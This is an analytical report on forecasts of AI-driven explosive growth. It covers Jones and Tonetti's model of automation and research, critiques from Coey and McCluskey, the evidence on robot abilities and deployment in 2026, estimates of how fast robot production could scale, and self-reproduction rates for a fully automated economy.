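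The loss is smaller in individual industries, partly because the experiment starts only in 1987 for most of them. It is 57% of TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and software, 20% in computers, and 28% in agriculture, where the experiment also starts in 1950. The experiment holds the pace of machine improvement fixed, although companies would presumably have done different research if they could not use the results on new tasks. Jones and Tonetti accept this and present the result as accounting, not as an estimate of what would have happened.

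### How much rests on the ratings

If ChatGPT overstated the automation rate by a factor of two, concentration explains only about 1.2 points of the 2.3% growth in labour's productivity, leaving up to 1.1% a year for the baseline, which is nearly all of TFP growth. The minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and in software it becomes negative. Jones and Tonetti leave the corresponding entries for lost growth blank. By their formula, the minimum loss for private business that one could establish from the data would be no more than about 4% of TFP growth, compared with 87% at the original automation rate.

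These figures are minimums, so halving the rate would leave the method unable to show whether automation contributed a lot or a little. The evidence therefore supports the claim that most past growth depended on automation only if the ratings are accurate to well within a factor of two, and nobody has yet checked them against human historians' judgments.

The result is also sensitive to σ because the calculation divides the automation rate by 1 − σ, so a lower σ shrinks the effect that the same ratings imply. With the full automation rate, the lost share is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, where a loss above 100% means that TFP would have fallen. In the January slides, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 as their main value, and halving the automation rate still left a loss of 45%. When they moved to 0.3, their main result became more believable but also more dependent on ChatGPT's ratings.

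### From automation to ideas and back

For the forecast, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, which produces ideas that make machines much better at every task and people slightly better. As machines improve and wages rise, firms find it cheaper to use machines for some of the tasks that people still do. Output then rises, and research spending rises with it, which produces more ideas. Research uses the same goods and services as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research.

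Low returns to research, which Bloom and colleagues estimate at one third, and an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3 both slow the loop.

Jones and Tonetti run the loop with two rates of machine improvement. The first assumes that machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business. The second assumes that machines everywhere improve 9.5 points faster, as they have in the computer industry. In both, people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year. The resulting growth rates are for income per person. Total output grows about one point faster because they assume the population grows by 1% a year.

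If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For 75 years, growth is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. After that, full automation makes growth explode in Jones and Tonetti's sense, meaning that income becomes infinite at a finite date, while growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year if people keep 3% of tasks.

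Part of even this slow acceleration comes from Jones and Tonetti's assumption that a drag on growth from sources other than automation fades to zero. The historical accounts imply that these "other" sources of productivity, such as how well the economy allocates its resources, subtracted 0.6 percentage points a year from growth. That is slightly more than the whole predicted increase from 2% to 2.5%, so the loop may contribute less to the early acceleration than the simulation suggests.

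At the computer industry's pace, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks are never automated. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the long-run US rate, so its dates are better read as intervals of ten years to pass 6%, twenty to approach 10%, and less than forty to reach infinite income. The incomes Jones and Tonetti report imply average growth of about 14% a year in the 2040s, so growth would pass the 30% threshold only in the 2050s.

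The table shows how the projections have changed. Jones presented the latest set on 1 May 2026.

| Version | Pace of machine improvement | Growth in 2040 | Income per person in 2040, compared with constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Historical (the only projection) | 1.8% | 4% higher |
| March 2026 | Historical | 2.2% | 3% higher |
| March 2026 | Computer industry | 9.6% | 2.4 times as high |
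| May 2026 | Historical | 2.3% | 4% higher |
| May 2026 | Computer industry | 13.0% | 3.2 times as high |

The slow projection has barely changed, but the fast one has become faster, and the May figures imply that growth would pass 30% before 2050. Descriptions of the work from early 2026 do not cover this case. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, reports that weak links delay explosive growth by 75 years. This fairly described the only projection they had then, which Jones also presented that month.

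### Measuring the strength of the loop

Jones and Tonetti sum up the loop in one number, Φ (phi). If total output rises by 1%, research spending also rises by 1%, and the stock of ideas eventually grows by a third of 1%. Φ is the percentage by which those ideas, and the additional machines they lead to, ultimately raise income per person. Each trip round the loop adds less than the one before if Φ is below 1, and more if Φ is above 1, in which case growth explodes.

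The formula, for the case in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, is

Φ = returns to research × (people's gain + machines' gain × capital's share / labour's share).

The two gains are the percentage improvements that follow from 1% more ideas. For people, the gain is 0.5. For machines it is 4.13 at the historical pace and 9.96 at the computer industry's pace. Capital's share settles at a little over 36%, so the ratio of the shares is about 0.57. This gives

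⅓ × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) = 0.95 at the historical pace, and

⅓ × (0.5 + 9.96 × 0.57) = 2.06 at the computer industry's pace.

With Φ at 0.95, growth from the loop would fade without population growth, which adds a further 1% to output each year. With that addition, long-run growth is 0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95), or 19% a year, for income per person and about 20% for total output. The economy approaches these rates very slowly, and in this case the historical pace never produces explosive growth of 30% a year.

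The 19% figure is sensitive to its inputs because the formula divides by a number close to zero. A Φ of 0.90 gives 9%, and a Φ of 0.97 gives 32%. If the population stopped growing, long-run growth would be zero at any Φ below 1. The doubts about ChatGPT's ratings also apply to this figure, because Φ depends on the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti approximate Φ as (0.5% + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / 3%, where 3% is the economy's initial growth. Halving the measured automation rate gives a Φ of about 0.57 and long-run growth of 1.3% a year, though this is only a rough guide because other parts of the calibration would also change.

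With Φ at 2.06, the remaining question is when the explosion comes. Jones and Tonetti estimate the date with a simplified equation in which the growth rate depends only on income:

growth rate = 4.2% × income^(Φ − 1).

Income starts at 1 and growth at 4.2%. Since Φ − 1 is 1.06, each doubling of income slightly more than doubles the growth rate. The first doubling takes almost 12 years, the second less than 6 and the third less than 3. Infinitely many doublings fit into

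1 / (1.06 × 0.042) ≈ 23 years.

In the full simulation, the explosion takes about 40 years. The shortcut tracks one quantity where the full model has two, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the slow pace to the time the economy needs to automate its last weak links. By the same shortcut, the explosion can be more than a century away even when Φ is above 1. In January, Jones and Tonetti had a Φ of 1.40 and initial growth of 1.4%, which implied an explosion in 178 years. If capital's share stayed at its 2023 level of 42% instead of settling at 36%, Φ would be 1.16 at the historical pace, and with initial growth of 2% the explosion would take about 300 years.

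### Whether AI changes the loop itself

Coey objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. A growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. Coey considers the model a reasonable way to measure past automation but doubts that it will change the minds of people who expect AI to be different. Coey also lists several features that a model of AI might need.

One possibility, raised by Coey, is that research will target bottlenecks instead of all tasks equally. But companies already had a reason to target bottlenecks between 1950 and 2023, and the measured automation rate includes the effect of any targeting they did. Targeting would therefore raise growth above what that rate implies only if AI makes research easier to target, or if the rewards for automating the last tasks become much larger. Both are plausible. If they raised the automation rate from 1.7% to 2.7%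 a year, the approximation above would put Φ at about 1.5 instead of 1.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment and can do tasks alongside people and ordinary machines. This could relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model, but how much depends on which tasks are left. Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely at any task where machines are cheaper, so digital workers change the outcome only at tasks where machines would have stayed uncompetitive if past trends had continued. Software engineering, Coey's example, may be such a task, but digital workers would need bodies to rewire a building.

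A similar objection applies to how the model handles research. It has a single stock of ideas, so it treats AI that improves AI like any other discovery. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which feedback among research sectors can produce an explosion despite bottlenecks. Coey adds that AI may raise the returns to research by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. If the returns rose from one third to one half and nothing else changed, Φ would be 1.43 at the historical pace, well into the explosive range. Yet by the shortcut, starting from 2% growth, the explosion would still be more than a century away.

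Coey's last objection is that Jones and Tonetti calibrate the model on many decades of history, while Coey thinks the AI progress of the last three to five years should change our view of the underlying process. The March draft does not cite Coey's post, which appeared eighteen days earlier and discussed the January projection. But the draft partly meets the objection with its computer-industry case, which shows what would happen if history stopped being a guide to the speed of automation. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building models that include them.

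### Whether the last human tasks fall much sooner

Peter McCluskey, who writes Bayesian Investor, accepts more of the model than Coey does and mainly disputes its dates. By the time he posted in July 2026, Jones and Tonetti had lowered σ to 0.2. McCluskey argues, correctly within the model, that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and that the automation rate matters instead.

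McCluskey expects the automation rate to depart from its historical trend because AI systems began, about a decade ago, to learn in ways that carry over from one task to another. The data in the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. As evidence, McCluskey cites measurements by the research organisation METR that show AI completing increasingly long tasks. These measurements cover cognitive work, but McCluskey claims that the pattern will extend to physical work. McCluskey expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at any of Jones and Tonetti's example tasks that the economy needs for growth, including rewiring renovated buildings. Shortages after that would involve inputs such as energy.

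Jones and Tonetti call their two cases "two extremes" and expect the real transition to mix them. This fairly describes the industries they measured, but McCluskey's scenario is far outside that range. For the human share of tasks to fall from 19% in 2023 to 1% in 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, compared with about 4% in the computer industry. McCluskey's scenario requires somewhat less automation than this, because people could keep doing tasks such as professional sport without holding up production.

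Jones responds to such timetables with the history of driverless cars. They completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and more than twenty years later the technology is still spreading. Learning to handle the last few difficult situations took most of that time. One technology cannot settle the matter, especially if the new systems learn more generally than those of 2005, but it shows how long it can take to get from an impressive demonstration to full automation.

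McCluskey also says that Jones and Tonetti's model would produce growth of at least 30% by 2040 under McCluskey's own assumptions. A rough calculation suggests this is possible, but only if machines also improve quickly. The calculation assumes that machines can do every task from 2030 and keeps the model's other settings: the economy invests 20% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and the stock of machines starts at 2.5 times yearly output. With these settings, the stock initially grows by 3% a year. If machines improve by 10% a year, as in the computer-industry case, output growth starts at about 13% a year and reaches 30% after roughly ten years, in 2040. If they improve by 4% a year, the historical pace, growth starts at about 7% and takes some thirty years to reach 30%.

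## When robots could do physical work in large numbers

The rough calculation that reached 30% growth in 2040 assumed that machines could do every task from 2030, including wiring buildings and repairing pipes. Robots would first have to become able to do such physical work, and factories would then have to build them in large numbers. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, published in early 2024, found the argument for explosive growth vaguest on physical work, because its supporters rarely explained how advances in thinking would carry over to robots. Ben Jones, a Northwestern University economist who reviewed Davidson's report (and is not the Jones of the earlier sections), doubted the 30% figure. But he accepted that robots with human-level physical and mental abilities could bring "really rapid growth".

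### Whether robots lack control or hardware

Binder argues that robot hardware is already good enough, but that robots lack competent control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but the arms could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance, at great cost. People have operated machines remotely to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also done so to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Binder expects that an AI able to do every remote job could operate such machines too, because jobs like animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and predicting how physical objects behave.

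Binder also points to amputees who farm and weld with split hooks, two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. This shows how much a good controller can do with a crude hand, though most amputees also have one intact hand to help. Factories could also change the work to suit the machine, for example by mounting a tool directly on a robot arm so it doesn't need to be gripped.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) separates the effect of control from that of hardware by comparing a person and AI models operating the same robot arm and gripper. The arm moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, controlled either remotely by a person or by one of four publicly available AI models. The best model took about seven times as long per item as the human operator.

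The hardware also slows the work. In *Introducing PhAIL*, the company that runs the test reports that people move 1,331 items an hour by hand. Its presentation *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026) puts the best model at 5% of human throughput. If that means 5% of the by-hand rate, the model was about 20 times slower than a person. Control would account for a factor of seven, and the arm, the gripper and the remote operation for a factor of about three. Binder would then be right about the larger part of the gap, but even with a perfect controller, this arm would still be much slower than a human picker.

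The four models in that test were fairly small. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) tested general-purpose language models at controlling robots, apparently in simulation. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, succeeded in about 83% of 1,000 attempts. The median attempt took 6.4 minutes, but about 80% of that time was spent waiting for the model to respond. With instant responses, it would have taken little more than a minute. These results support Binder's view that general intelligence carries over to operating machines, and they suggest that faster computing could remove much of the delay.

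### Training data, touch and unfamiliar places

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but no comparable record exists of how hands grip, push and twist. Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect physical work to be automated later than office work, partly because office work leaves documents and meeting notes behind, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works*, a task-by-task review of robot abilities, reports that Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing shoes, and it succeeded 70% of the time. With 3,000 demonstrations of a messier version, it succeeded 40% of the time.

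AI may be able to collect the data itself. In *CAPEX* (2026), an AI model operated a robot and kept its successful attempts as training demonstrations. An improved method cut the model fees per successful demonstration from $9.15 to $1.83, and the time from 40 minutes to under 7. At those rates, 2,000 demonstrations would cost about $3,700 in fees and take one robot nine days, although a task as hard as lacing shoes would probably cost more. The method worked only with a strong general model, and produced just 5 successes in 350 attempts with a weaker one.

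Robots may also need fewer demonstrations. *RESET* (2026) gave an AI one demonstration of each task and let it practise in simulation. The resulting programs succeeded in 223 of 280 trials on four real robots. The three robots with fixed bases succeeded in 88% of their trials, but the fourth, a Unitree G1 humanoid, succeeded in only 13 of 40.

Touch is a separate difficulty for robots. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, describing a set of everyday challenges, explains that a robot peeling an orange has to balance forces carefully to avoid damaging the fruit. According to Epoch AI, the company's robots succeeded in about 52% of attempts at these challenges. One robot could unlock a door with a key, but it took about five times as long as a person and may have been trained on that particular lock.

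Epoch AI thinks the main bottleneck is transfer, a robot's ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Keeping everything in the same place partly avoids this problem in factories, but that isn't possible in homes or on construction sites. At the time of the review, nobody had shown a robot connecting the cables inside a computer case, which is much simpler than Jones and Tonetti's example of rewiring a renovated building.

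Transfer to new settings has improved since then. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoids made by the US company Figure completed 56% of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Without Figure's data on human behaviour, the same kind of model completed 9%. A shortage of suitable data therefore explained much of the earlier failure, but people would still have to finish nearly half the jobs.

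### What robots did in paid work

The most reliable robots do simple, repetitive work in places arranged to suit them, and few of them look human. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows thousands of kinds of warehouse items at close to human speed and signals for help when it cannot handle one. Roboticists told Epoch AI that such warehouse systems are more than 99% reliable. In commercial laundries, robots from DYNA Robotics folded over 200,000 towels in three months, and 99% passed the quality check.

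Humanoid robots had more mixed results in factories in 2026. In late June, eight robots from the Chinese company AgiBot loaded and unloaded a tablet production line at Longcheer Technology, working day and night for six days. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) calls this a validation run in which the robots stayed accurate to within a millimetre. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* gives a success rate of 99.9% over 140 continuous hours at Longcheer.

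Xiaomi's humanoids had a harder job, fitting nuts on the company's electric car line in Beijing. Over three hours, they kept up with the line's 76-second cycle and succeeded 90.2% of the time. Trained workers succeed more than 99% of the time, according to Live in the Future. At the robots' success rate, an eight-hour shift would produce about 37 failures at one station. Xiaomi's chief executive called the robots interns, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*.

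The same tracker lists a Toyota factory in Canada that tested three Digit humanoids, made by Agility Robotics, for a year and then signed a contract for seven. The robots unload boxes of parts from automated carts. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* reports that Digit roughly matches the cost of human labour at a factory owned by the parts maker Schaeffler. IIoT World puts Digit's total at over 65,000 operating hours across all customers, about as many as 33 full-time workers work in a year.

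Most humanoids are still slow. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech said in January that its latest model was at most half as efficient as a human worker, as MERICS's *UBTech* reports. BMW's head of logistics said in August that the Figure robots on trial in South Carolina were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

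A slow robot can still be profitable. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks if it works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. At a quarter of human speed, it would take 24 weeks. Even a $130,000 robot, the price Epoch AI gives for Figure's humanoid, would pay for itself in about two years at that speed, not counting the cost of electricity, computing and repairs.

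Frequent interruptions are more damaging. In the bin-picking test, the best model ran for about four minutes between human interventions. If each intervention takes one minute, a single attendant can look after five robots. At 5% of human throughput each, the five together would pick a quarter of what the attendant could pick by hand. Success rates don't measure the attendant's work, and *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that researchers also report setup work, resets and interventions.

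Few humanoids do industrial work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1* (2026) counts 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year. Over 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection, and only 18%, or about 4,000, to manufacturing and warehouses. Ben Armstrong of MIT told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", since simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. This is a reason to doubt humanoids rather than automation, and the effect on growth does not depend on whether the robots are humanoid.

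### How fast production could grow

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how quickly factories could build robots if robots became able to do most manual work. They looked first at current trends and past surges in demand, then at the factories and components that robot makers would need.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
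|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Growth has slowed slightly. Counterpoint Research expects shipments of over 50,000 in 2026, about three times its count for 2025, which implies a doubling time of just over seven months. The counts are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone.

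Denain and Rivière looked at wars for evidence on how much a sudden surge in demand could speed up production. In the table, a multiplier of 1.25 means that each year's output was 25% higher than the previous year's.

| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
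| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They judge that a ratio of 1.4 to 2.2 is typical of the most comparable cases. Production of quadruped robots, for example, now grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying that growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2 to 5.1, so production would double every five to seven months instead of every ten.

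In their scenario, demand for humanoids begins to surge at the end of 2027, when output has reached about 200,000 a year. This starting point still looks reasonable. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, which is a rate of 64,000 a year. If that rate doubles every nine months, as the scenario assumes, it will reach about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027. Growth at wartime rates would then bring output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

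Robot production could grow faster or slower than wartime production did. Robots that replace manual workers would be worth far more to investors than tanks or shells, and that might speed up production. But robot makers can't order car factories to build robots, the way wartime governments could order them to build tanks.

### Factories and gears

The second half of the study gives lower figures, because new factories take time to build and some components are scarce. Tesla's Shanghai car factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is achievable in China regardless of cost, although ten to twelve is usual. A new factory in most Western countries takes more than two years, but companies there could convert a car factory in six to ten months.

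Denain and Rivière estimated how much factory space robots need using Agility's factory in Oregon, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They cut that target by 40% because it was probably optimistic. At the reduced output per square foot, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Some 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, so the number of workers would not be a serious obstacle.

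Components are a tighter constraint. Manufacturers already make enough cameras, batteries and bearings for far more robots than anyone builds today, but precision gears, known as reducers, are scarcer. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, among others. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which is enough of each type for 500,000 humanoids if robot makers could buy the entire supply and leave none for other industries.

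Suppliers of reducers can expand production because the parts require tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of computer chips, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 without a surge in demand, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold with one. The main risk of a shortage comes from the robots' hands. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and designs of that kind could triple the number of reducers per robot.

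Building capacity would take much of 2028, leaving about two years of full-speed production. Denain and Rivière conclude that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. The market research firm IDC (2026), which does not assume a surge in demand, forecasts 510,000 in 2030. Omdia, another such firm, forecasts that shipments could pass 1 million a year by the early 2030s (cited in Fortune, 2026).

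### Robots compared with the manual workforce

Denain and Rivière note that billions of people do physical work, and this section uses 2 billion as a round number. A person works perhaps 40 hours a week. Epoch AI uses a figure of 20 hours a day for robots, which is 140 hours a week. One robot therefore does the work of 3.5 people if it works at human speed, and slightly less than the work of one person if it works at a quarter of that speed.

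The number of robots at work depends on total production up to that point. The table assumes that production grows at a steady percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, and that no robot wears out before 2031. Both assumptions are generous, the first because Denain and Rivière expect most of the growth to come late.

| Humanoids built per year, end of 2030 | Total built in 2028–2030 | Workers matched at human speed | Workers matched at quarter speed | Share of 2 billion workers, at human speed |
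|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 1.9 million | 7 million | 1.7 million | 0.3% |
| 3 million | 3.1 million | 11 million | 2.7 million | 0.5% |
| 5 million | 4.5 million | 16 million | 3.9 million | 0.8% |
| 10 million | 7.5 million | 26 million | 6.6 million | 1.3% |

Even if capable robots arrived by the end of 2027, humanoids would add little more than 1% to the world's manual labour by the end of 2030. This is a serious problem for forecasts that physical work will stop being a bottleneck around 2030.

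Uncertainty about robot output in 2030 is a much smaller problem for forecasts about 2040. If annual output started at 10 million in 2030 and doubled every year, robots working at human speed would match all 2 billion workers in a little over five years. If it started at 3 million, they would take seven years. A threefold difference in 2030 output moves the date by less than two years, but the doubling time matters much more. If output stayed at 10 million a year, building the same number of robots would take more than half a century.

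### What the production estimate leaves out

The most important omission from Denain and Rivière's timelines is robots that build robots. They mostly set this aside because it would matter only after factories had built many capable robots, and they expect it to shorten the timelines after the first few waves of production. Extra labour alone would not speed up production much, because labour is not the scarce input at the assembly stage. The 160,000 people who would build and run factories for 10 million humanoids a year do as much work as about 46,000 robots at human speed, which is less than two days of those factories' output. Robots would speed up production mainly if they shortened construction, for instance by working through the night, or helped to make more gears and machine tools.

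The study also assumes that ordinary managers and engineers direct the expansion. Very capable AI could plan factories faster, find substitutes for scarce parts and design robots that need fewer reducers, which would raise the estimate. Binder assumes human-level AI but no other new technology, and expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of that AI's arrival. This roughly matches Denain and Rivière's wartime comparison, but is higher than the estimate they reach after considering factories and components.

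The table above covers only humanoids, so it understates the total. Production of robotic arms would rise to between 3 and 8 million a year by the end of 2030 if it grew at the rates Denain and Rivière suggest for established types of robot after a surge in demand. Arms can do much of the work in a factory, though they would draw on the same supply of precision gears as humanoids.

Other omissions make the estimate too high. It assumes that robots can already do most manual tasks when demand surges, but the humanoids of 2026 could not. If they reach that level in 2032 instead of 2027, the schedule moves back by about five years, although factories would be larger by then. The estimate also covers production worldwide, and Chinese companies make most humanoids. Countries that could not or would not buy from China would have to wait longer for their own factories.

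### Human workers directed by AI

Physical output could also rise before robots are plentiful. Davidson and Hadshar describe an earlier stage, AI-directed human labour, in which people do the physical work and AI tells them how. A worker might wear a camera and a microphone so that an AI could watch and advise at each step. AI would also use the recordings to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. None of this requires better robots, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at thinking.

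Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become twice as productive, firms would run three times as well, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gains gives 12, which they round down to 10.

The evidence for these factors is thin, and the two describe their work as a rough research note. For workers, they cite studies in which a firm's best employees produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. For firms, they cite evidence that the top ones are about three times as productive as average. But a top firm may owe its lead to better machines, a strong brand or more skilled employees, and AI advice can't supply the first two. If the lead comes from more skilled employees, the estimate counts that advantage twice. They offer no data for the doubling of the manual workforce, though it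 fits the earlier assumption that cognitive and manual labour are equally large.

The estimate also leaves out the machines that the additional workers would need. If the first and third factors quadrupled effective labour while the stock of machines stayed the same, output would only double, assuming that labour receives two-thirds of income and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 0.5. If better management then tripled the output of workers and machines alike, output would rise sixfold in total. If it tripled only the workers' productivity, effective labour would rise 12-fold and output about 2.6-fold.

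If physical output rose sixfold over ten years, it would grow by about 20% a year. A 2.6-fold rise would mean about 10% a year. Either would be extraordinary, and could help build the first robot factories. But the gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

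## How fast a fully automated industry could expand

Fast growth can continue after the one-time gain from AI-directed human labour only if machines build more machines, and the growth rate depends on how quickly they can do so. Researchers who estimate this speed usually assume that machines can already do every task in production and that technology otherwise stays as it is today.

### From one machine to a whole economy

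An automated economy with one kind of machine grows fastest when it reinvests all its output, as the bread economy does at its upper bound. Its growth rate is then the yearly output per dollar of machines, after paying for materials, minus the share of machines that wears out each year. If $1 of machines yields $0.50 a year after materials and 8% of machines wear out each year, the growth rate is 0.42 a year. The doubling time is ln(2) / 0.42, or about 1.7 years.

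This is a continuous rate, meaning that new machines start contributing immediately. A continuous rate of 0.42 compounds to 52% growth over a year. The 30% threshold for explosive growth corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.26, or a doubling time of about 2.6 years.

Real machines come from a chain of suppliers that would have to grow too. Suppose a factory makes $1 of machines a year with $1 of equipment, and 10% of all equipment wears out each year. If materials were free, the factory could grow at a rate of 0.9 per year. But each $1 of machines also takes $0.50 of steel, and a steelworks needs $2 of equipment for every $1 of steel it makes in a year. The steelworks therefore needs $1 of equipment to supply the factory, which brings the total to $2. Replacing worn-out equipment uses $0.20 of the $1 of new machines and leaves $0.80 for expansion, so the factory and steelworks together grow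 at a rate of 0.8 / 2, or 0.4 per year.

Input-output tables extend this bookkeeping to hundreds of industries. Government statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from whom, then add up the answers. The resulting table shows, for example, how much electricity and ore goes into a dollar of aluminium. Other official data show how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out. If nobody consumes anything, each industry's output has to cover the materials that other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out equipment, and new equipment for expansion:

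x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x is the list of every industry's yearly output and g is the growth rate. A, D and B are tables of, respectively, the materials, replacements and equipment each industry needs per dollar of output. The maximum self-reproduction rate is the value of g that solves this equation with every industry growing at the same pace. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can grow this fast.

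### What US production data imply

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) solved this equation for 398 US industries, using official 2017 tables. Binder counted $27 trillion of private buildings and equipment, and added $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power utilities because private industry depends on them. If labour were free and plants kept their present hours, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 per year and double in 1.1 years.

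Automated labour could be cheap, though not free. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot working almost around the clock replaces about four full-time employees, and that an AI server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130. The server figure assumes that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the same best guess that Erdil and Besiroglu used. On these assumptions, about 15 cents of equipment replaces each dollar of yearly manual wages, and the growth rate falls only from 0.61 to 0.56. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.33, still above the explosive threshold.

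Costs could be more than ten times Binder's central figures. Plausible estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of up to 10,000. The best robot in the bin-picking test worked at 5% of human speed, and robots that slow would make robot labour 20 times as expensive. Binder accepts that growth could be much slower if computing cost a thousand times more, but expects such costs to fall quickly.

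Running hours make a bigger difference, because most US factories stand idle for much of the week. If every plant ran around the clock and stopped only for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency, the rate would be 0.79. With no stops, it would be 1.26. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between these two cases. The calculation assumes that machines wear out at the same yearly rate however long they run. If wear rose in proportion to output, the rate would be about 0.03 lower in the emergency case and 0.09 lower with no stops.

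The table shows how the growth rate changes as Binder adds each cost.

| Costs included so far | Present hours | Around the clock, with maintenance stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Doubled mining and fossil fuel costs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
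| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Before subtracting consumption, the automated economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.59 to 0.95 per year, so it doubles every 9 to 14 months. With consumption, it doubles every 1.2 to 2.2 years. At present running hours, consumption lowers growth to 26% a year, slightly below the explosive threshold.

Other rich countries have similar production methods. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 17 of these countries and the United States, using coarser data. Germany had the lowest rate, at 0.39. After excluding the unreliable figures for Britain and Ireland, Binder found an average of 0.54, the same as for the United States in these data.

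All these figures depend on full automation, and the tables contain no evidence about whether it will happen. Grilo (2026) makes this criticism in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, concluding that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is. Industry could expand without automating services such as babysitting, but the robots of 2026 could not do most industrial jobs either.

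### Two simpler estimates

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a similar doubling time in a research note for Forethought, using rougher methods. Their first method starts from US manufacturing in 2022, which added about 48 cents of value for each dollar of its physical capital. If all of that value became new capital, the stock would double in about two years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure by judgement. Construction time and the cost of robot labour would slow the doubling, while operating around the clock would speed it up. They also expect very capable AI management to make the doubling two to four times as fast. Their final estimate is a doubling time of a year or less.

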